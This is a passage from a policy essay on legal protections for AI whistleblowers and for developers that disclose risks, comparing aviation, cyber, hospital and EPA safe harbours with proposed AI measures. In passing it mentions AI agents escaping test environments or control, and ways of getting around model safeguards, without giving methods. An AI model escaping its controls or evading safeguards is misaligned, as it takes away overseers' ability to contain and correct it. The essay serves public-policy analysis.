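| The Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress | Lawful through secure channels, with protection from reprisal | Protected |
| California's attorney general | Probably a crime | Protected only if SB 53 covers her and the danger |
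| A journalist | Probably a crime | Often no crime, but her employer can dismiss her |

The Espionage Act makes it a crime to deliberately give national-defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it, with no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, sent a news site one classified report about Russian election hacking. In 2018 a court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

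SB 53 would be a poor guide for this engineer. It names the state attorney general as a proper recipient of reports, but that doesn't entitle the attorney general to see federal secrets. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it probably wouldn't cover the danger of the Pentagon using the model as intended, though it might cover the danger of the model escaping control. The law also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so an agency could weaken a state protection through the terms it negotiates with the developer. California officials may also forward employees' reports to the federal government, so the agency could receive a warning she meant for someone else.

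If an engineer at a private contractor tells a journalist about an unclassified finding, the First Amendment doesn't stop the company from dismissing her. She could also face legal trouble for revealing trade secrets or technical data covered by export controls. Chambers had protection when she spoke to a newspaper because she worked for the government, so an engineer doing the same job at a contractor lacks that protection. The European directive would not solve the problem either, because it leaves rules on classified information intact and the AI Act excludes models used solely for military purposes.

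If the Pentagon wanted to keep an engineer's finding about a danger quiet, it could classify the finding and tell the developer that it would prefer another engineer on the project. The contractor laws would still protect her report to Congress. Federal law also forbids officials to revoke her security clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but if they did, she could appeal only within the executive branch, not in court. She might be unable to do her job while she waited for a decision.

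The public could still learn about the danger without anyone committing a crime. The Pentagon could declassify the finding, or a member of Congress could describe it in a debate or hearing, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the engineer can't make a member do this, and few have been willing to reveal secrets. The federal bill would strengthen her protection against dismissal for reporting a danger to national security, but it would not give her a right to tell the public.

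### An office that pays for warnings

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies and reward the people who submit them. They base it on the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects because of a tip. They suggest a larger share for AI staff, who may be giving up very well-paid careers, unless the fines are high enough to make up for that. People could report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and a separate advice service would help them judge whether they had good reason to suspect a violation.

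This would not work well with SB 53's fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo risked. More importantly, there would be no fine to share if the company had broken no law. People who reported dangers the law doesn't yet cover would get no reward unless Congress funded one separately.

Rewards could also attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say it had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through the tips, or about 500 to 830 tips per employee. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage if investigators reject them. That is a good answer when the penalty is a fine after a long investigation, but it is weaker when officials can restrict a model within days, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 after a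 company reported a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards. An AI office would need to check a report before passing it to anyone with the power to take a model off the market.

Another objection is that the office could leak. A tip about how to get around a model's safeguards is useful to criminals, and a database of such tips would be a target for foreign spies. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity, but an anonymous website would still be the wrong place to submit the engineer's classified finding. The office would need cleared staff and secure networks to receive it lawfully. Anonymity might not protect her if only five people had seen the test. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of those four, including Winner, lost it.

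The office's independence would matter as much as its security. At least 40 percent of the people in the same sample doubted that anyone would act on their report. An engineer would have more reason to doubt this if the office belonged to the department that bought the model. Congress could instead put the office under an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, though neither could publish classified findings on its own authority.

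## Legal safe harbours for companies that disclose, and limits on retaliation

Whistleblower laws can protect an engineer from her employer, but they don't help a company that wants to publish a finding its government customer will dislike. The company would need either a safe harbour or a limit on what officials can do to it. A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a person or company from specified penalties if they meet certain conditions, such as prompt disclosure. American law has many safe harbours against lawsuits, fines and prosecution, but they offer little protection from exclusion or an export letter, the penalties Anthropic faced in 2026.

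### What existing safe harbours cover

Under a 1995 securities law, investors usually can't win damages over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company published meaningful warnings with it. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Competitors can exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department does not prosecute the first member of a cartel to confess, if it cooperates.

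Protection against losing a contract or licence is much rarer. A pilot who reports a mistake can avoid a licence suspension, and a hospital can't lose its accreditation for reporting medical errors to a safety organisation. Officials deciding whether to bar a contractor from government work must consider whether it promptly reported its own misconduct, but they can still bar it. None of these rules would stop an agency from choosing another supplier after an unwelcome report. The company could argue that the agency was punishing its speech, but it would have to prove that motive, and the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed about motive.

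A safe harbour that stops agencies from dropping suppliers for disclosing risks is hard to write. A law can forbid fines for violations that the company reported, because an agency has to name a violation to impose a fine. But an agency that wants to drop a supplier may only have to let the contract run out, and it can cite price or performance as the reason.

Immunity from lawsuits may not be enough to make a company publish if it fears retaliation. In the earlier worked example, publishing was worth 15 to a company, and seeing another company punished raised its expected loss from retaliation to 19.6. Suppose 3 in expected legal costs had already been subtracted from the 15. Complete immunity would then raise the value of publishing to 18, which is still less than 19.6, so the company would stay silent. Halving the chance of retaliation would cut the expected loss to 9.8, and the company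 would publish even without immunity.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

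The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, normally within ten days of the event.
2. NASA checks whether it describes a crime or an accident. Those reports go to the authorities and get no protection.
3. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the sender and returns it as proof of reporting. It removes identifying details from the rest.
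4. Analysts warn the industry about urgent hazards, and NASA adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot shows the stamped proof. The FAA can still record the violation, but it does not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was unintentional and she has had no violations in the past five years.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. Pilots evidently trust the system, but nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since people choose whether to send them.

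AI developers lack this separation, because the federal testing centre, CAISI, is part of the department that sends export letters. Moving CAISI out of the department would remove that conflict. NASA also keeps pilots' reports anonymous, which would be harder to copy. Anonymity protects pilots because thousands of them could have made a given mistake, but only a few companies could have reported that an AI agent had escaped its test environment.

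### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. A company that discovers an attack can send technical details, such as the internet address the attack came from, to other companies or the Department of Homeland Security once it has removed personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and companies that exchange the information for security purposes don't violate antitrust law. The government can't release the information in response to freedom-of-information requests, and regulators generally can't use it to act against the company's lawful activities.

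The Act also mentions government contracts, but only to protect companies that don't share information. It gives agencies no authority to make sharing a condition of winning a contract. It does not stop an agency from dropping a company because of what the company shared.

Companies and agencies don't always share much even when the law protects them. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that participants in its automated sharing system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of threat details they shared fell by 93 percent. One federal agency that had supplied many of those details stopped sharing them, citing security concerns. The Act was in force throughout, so a lack of legal protection can't explain the decline.

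The protection is also temporary. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*. A stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections to last through 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Business groups have asked Congress to include the ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, but a standoff has lasted more than a year, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing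 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

It is hard to tell from the 2025 lapse how much sharing depends on legal protection, because the shutdown also sent home many of the officials who receive the information, and that alone could have reduced sharing.

AI developers could already use the Act for some findings. The Act covers ways to defeat a "security control", which might include a method of getting around a model's safeguards but almost certainly would not include a test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

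### Hospitals and polluters

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals study their mistakes without creating evidence for lawsuits. A hospital sends its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Courts and regulators usually can't obtain that analysis, though a judge can release it in a criminal case under strict conditions. Patients can still use their medical records to sue.

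The Act also bars accrediting bodies from penalising a hospital for taking part in good faith. Hospitals commonly use accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, so this is one of the existing rules that come closest to protecting an organisation's government business. However, it restricts only the accreditor, and AI developers that sell to the Pentagon do not go through an equivalent body.

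In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, but this figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than a count of injuries avoided.

The EPA's audit policy, first issued in 1995, reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. A company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60. It must have found the problem before the government or someone else was likely to. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. If the company meets all nine conditions, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine, though it can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A company that found the violation by chance can get a 75 percent reduction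 in the punitive part. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company.

Researchers have studied this policy more closely than most safe harbours. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if state law gave them immunity and if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later complied better, though they may already have been more careful. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that most of the violations companies disclosed were minor, often failures to file paperwork.

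The first of these results suggests that a safe harbour from fines works best when companies fear being fined. AI developers have little reason to fear fines, because few laws forbid dangerous capabilities and California's fines are small.

| Model | Who receives the report | Main protection | Protection for contracts or licences | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting | NASA | No fine or suspension | Yes, for an individual's licence | Many reports, without names |
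| Cyber sharing | Homeland Security or other companies | No lawsuit over the sharing, no antitrust claim | None for a company that shares | Usually nothing |
| Patient safety | A patient safety organisation | Courts usually can't obtain the analysis | Yes, for accreditation | Usually nothing |
| EPA audit policy | The EPA | Lower fines | None | Often the violation, since the policy does not promise secrecy |

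If Congress copied the cyber or hospital law for AI, the new law would encourage developers to disclose risks privately, but not publicly. Agencies might then learn about more dangers and the public about fewer.

### Proposals for AI

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes protecting outside researchers from the companies whose models they test. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who looks for flaws risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for reporting flaws. They also ask developers not to suspend researchers' accounts, and propose that independent reviewers or an appeals process decide who qualifies for this protection. More than 350 people signed an accompanying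 open letter.

With this protection, the public could learn about a danger even if the developer was too frightened to publish it. But a developer's promise would not bind the government. A developer that expects officials to answer a reported flaw with another export letter has a reason to keep outside testers away. Protection for researchers would therefore work better alongside limits on what officials can do with the researchers' findings.

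In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to developers' confidential information. They recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a model harms someone and nobody has to pay. Auditors could give boards and some regulators the full report and publish a redacted version.

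An outside auditor could check whether a company had softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers now substantially influence whether and when outside assessments of their confidential information are published. A safe harbour would not change that unless the audit contract also gave the auditor the right to publish. The paper recommends that government agencies require audits of the AI they buy, with stricter rules for defence. This would use the government's power as a customer to increase disclosure, but the public might be no better informed if only the Pentagon received the full audit report.

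Companies need protection for incident reports too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports on AI flaws and a central body to pass them to everyone affected. Its safe harbours would protect the people who find flaws, not the developer. California keeps developers' incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't protect developers from exclusion or an export letter.

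A law could fill this gap by combining NASA's separation from the enforcer with the EPA's deadlines. Developers would report to a body that neither buys nor licenses AI, and no agency could use a report made on time as grounds for excluding them. Officials could still restrict a model if they had evidence that it was dangerous, including evidence from the report, but they could not extend the restriction to the company's other business. Such a rule might not have prevented the June export letter, which targeted two models, but it would have stopped officials from using the same report to cancel unrelated contracts.

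### An antitrust waiver for safety talks

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

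Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law even if they have good motives. Executives who separately say that AI should slow down have not necessarily agreed to anything, and courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law. The subscribers will probably need evidence of an agreement beyond the public statements. But antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer might still tell executives to stop calling for a slowdown. If they stopped for that reason, the pressure would have come from private customers rather than officials.

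Companies can already share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An antitrust waiver could make it clearer that such exchanges are legal without covering prices or release dates. But it would then not cover agreements to delay new models, which are the most contested subject.

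The Defense Production Act offers a broader route, giving companies an antitrust defence for a "voluntary agreement" that the government sponsors, with officials present at the meetings. The same officials might be buying the companies' models or deciding on their chip licences. A waiver that they can grant and withdraw would give them another benefit to withhold from a company that offended them. A permanent exemption written into law would therefore protect candour better.

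Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would avoid giving companies a licence to collude. The antitrust agencies took this approach to cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break the law. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

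### Barring officials from punishing a refusal

In June 2026, Representative George Whitesides of California proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would change 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of the two statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic. The amendment would bar the Pentagon from using the statute to exclude a domestic company for "declining to waive" a contract term or for refusing terms that an official proposed (House Armed Services Committee, 2026).

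The amendment would also slow the process down. Before excluding a domestic company, the Pentagon would have to do the following:

- get a written recommendation from its procurement officials;
- tell the company what it was considering, and why, and allow 30 days for a reply;
- record its evidence and explain why milder measures would not work;
- tell Congress that it was not acting for a forbidden reason.

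The company would receive an unclassified summary detailed enough to let it respond. If a national security threat were imminent, the Pentagon could act without advance notice and give its explanations within three days, but the ban on punishing a refusal would still apply.

If this had been law in February 2026, and Hegseth had sent a notice on the day he announced the designation, Anthropic would have had until March 29 to answer. Michael would have had to write his memo before the decision, not three days after the announcement. He also could not have listed the company's insistence on stricter terms as a reason.

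By late July the House bill included the ban. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, report that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. By early December there was no sign that the ban had become law, and the two chambers could still drop it when they agree on a final text.

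Even if the amendment passes, it will not undo the Pentagon's remaining exclusion of Anthropic. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld rests on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the amendment does not change. Officials could use that law the next time a developer refuses a contract clause.

The amendment also lists refusing contract terms as a forbidden reason for retaliation, but not speech. A developer that accepted every clause and then published evidence of its model failing in military use would have to rely on the First Amendment for protection. Congress could fix this by adding lawful publication and advocacy to the list, and by making the same change to the 2018 Act.

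### Hearings, reasons and equal duties

A hearing before a penalty helps only if officials can't easily postpone it. The 2018 Act gives a company 30 days to respond, but lets an agency act first when national security is urgent. Anthropic could respond only after the government had acted. Judge Lin's permanent injunction, reported by Techdirt, came six months after the announcement, which was long enough for customers to leave. A law could require an outside judge to confirm the emergency within days, but neither the 2018 Act nor the House amendment does.

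Companies have even less protection against export decisions. When the Bureau of Industry and Security plans to refuse an ordinary licence application, it normally tells applicants why and gives them 20 days to respond. It can send an "is informed" letter without that warning. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court.

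Published reasons would help companies other than the one that receives the letter. In the worked example, a company was more willing to publish if it thought officials might have punished its competitor for something other than publishing. If Commerce named the flaw that led to a restriction and what the developer must do to have the restriction lifted, other developers could judge whether publication contributed to the decision. Export law generally keeps licensing information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest, so Congress would probably have to require a public summary. A dishonest official could still invent a reason, but a public reason would be easier to compare with later decisions.

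Disclosure laws that cover every developer could provide that comparison. Suppose five developers had to publish their models' error rates on the same military planning test, and the rates ranged from 4 to 9 percent. If the Pentagon excluded only the developer with a 6 percent rate, it would struggle to justify the decision by citing errors, because it had not excluded the developer with a 9 percent rate. Publishing also wouldn't make any developer look disloyal, because the law would require it.

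Such a duty is hard to write for military uses. California's law exempts dangers from lawful federal activity, and a state can't order a company to reveal classified results, so Congress would have to create the duty. Companies might also challenge the duty as compelled speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish factual test results would be easier to defend than a duty to give opinions on controversial subjects, but developers could still challenge it.

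### Objections and replies

Critics of safe harbours worry that a negligent company could confess and avoid paying its victims. The best existing models protect the report but do not excuse the conduct it describes. NASA's system excludes accidents, and the EPA's policy excludes serious harm. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Patient Safety Act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. An AI law could likewise leave test logs and internal messages available to plaintiffs. Developers would still have some fear of lawsuits, but complete secrecy would let them do what the tobacco companies did when they routed research through their lawyers.

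A company might also use disclosure to protect itself, by reporting trivial problems to look candid or by admitting a problem just before someone else exposes it. The EPA's conditions address late admissions. Under them, OpenAI's disclosures of the Hugging Face intrusion and the wiki episode would probably not have qualified, because outsiders announced both first. A 21-day limit would also have ruled out the oldest of its six further incidents, unless the company had only just discovered it. Trivial reports are harder to prevent. The receiving body could set a minimum level of seriousness, but developers would then have a reason to judge borderline cases too minor to report.

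Some findings would help criminals if developers published them in full. Developers could withhold the method, much as Brundage and colleagues would let auditors redact sensitive details. If a cyberattack depends on an unfixed flaw, the developer can publish the withheld details once the flaw is fixed. A method for making a biological weapon may never be safe to publish. A body other than the model's customer should approve the redactions, because the customer might remove an embarrassing error rate along with the dangerous details.

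The government's strongest objection is that it needs to choose its suppliers freely, especially for war. The House amendment leaves it considerable freedom to do so, since the Pentagon could still buy from another developer, let Anthropic's contract expire or end it for convenience. It could no longer call a company a security risk for refusing its terms. The Pentagon might reply that another contractor could build Claude into a weapons system, which would then be subject to Anthropic's limits. But the Pentagon can specify what that system must do and reject it if the model refuses, without excluding Claude from every other contractor's work.

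This freedom also limits how much the amendment could reassure a developer. Officials who wanted to punish a company quietly could let its contract lapse without giving a reason, and the amendment would not apply. It would protect companies better against penalties that affect more than the government's own purchases. Such penalties threatened to cost Anthropic far more than its contract was worth.
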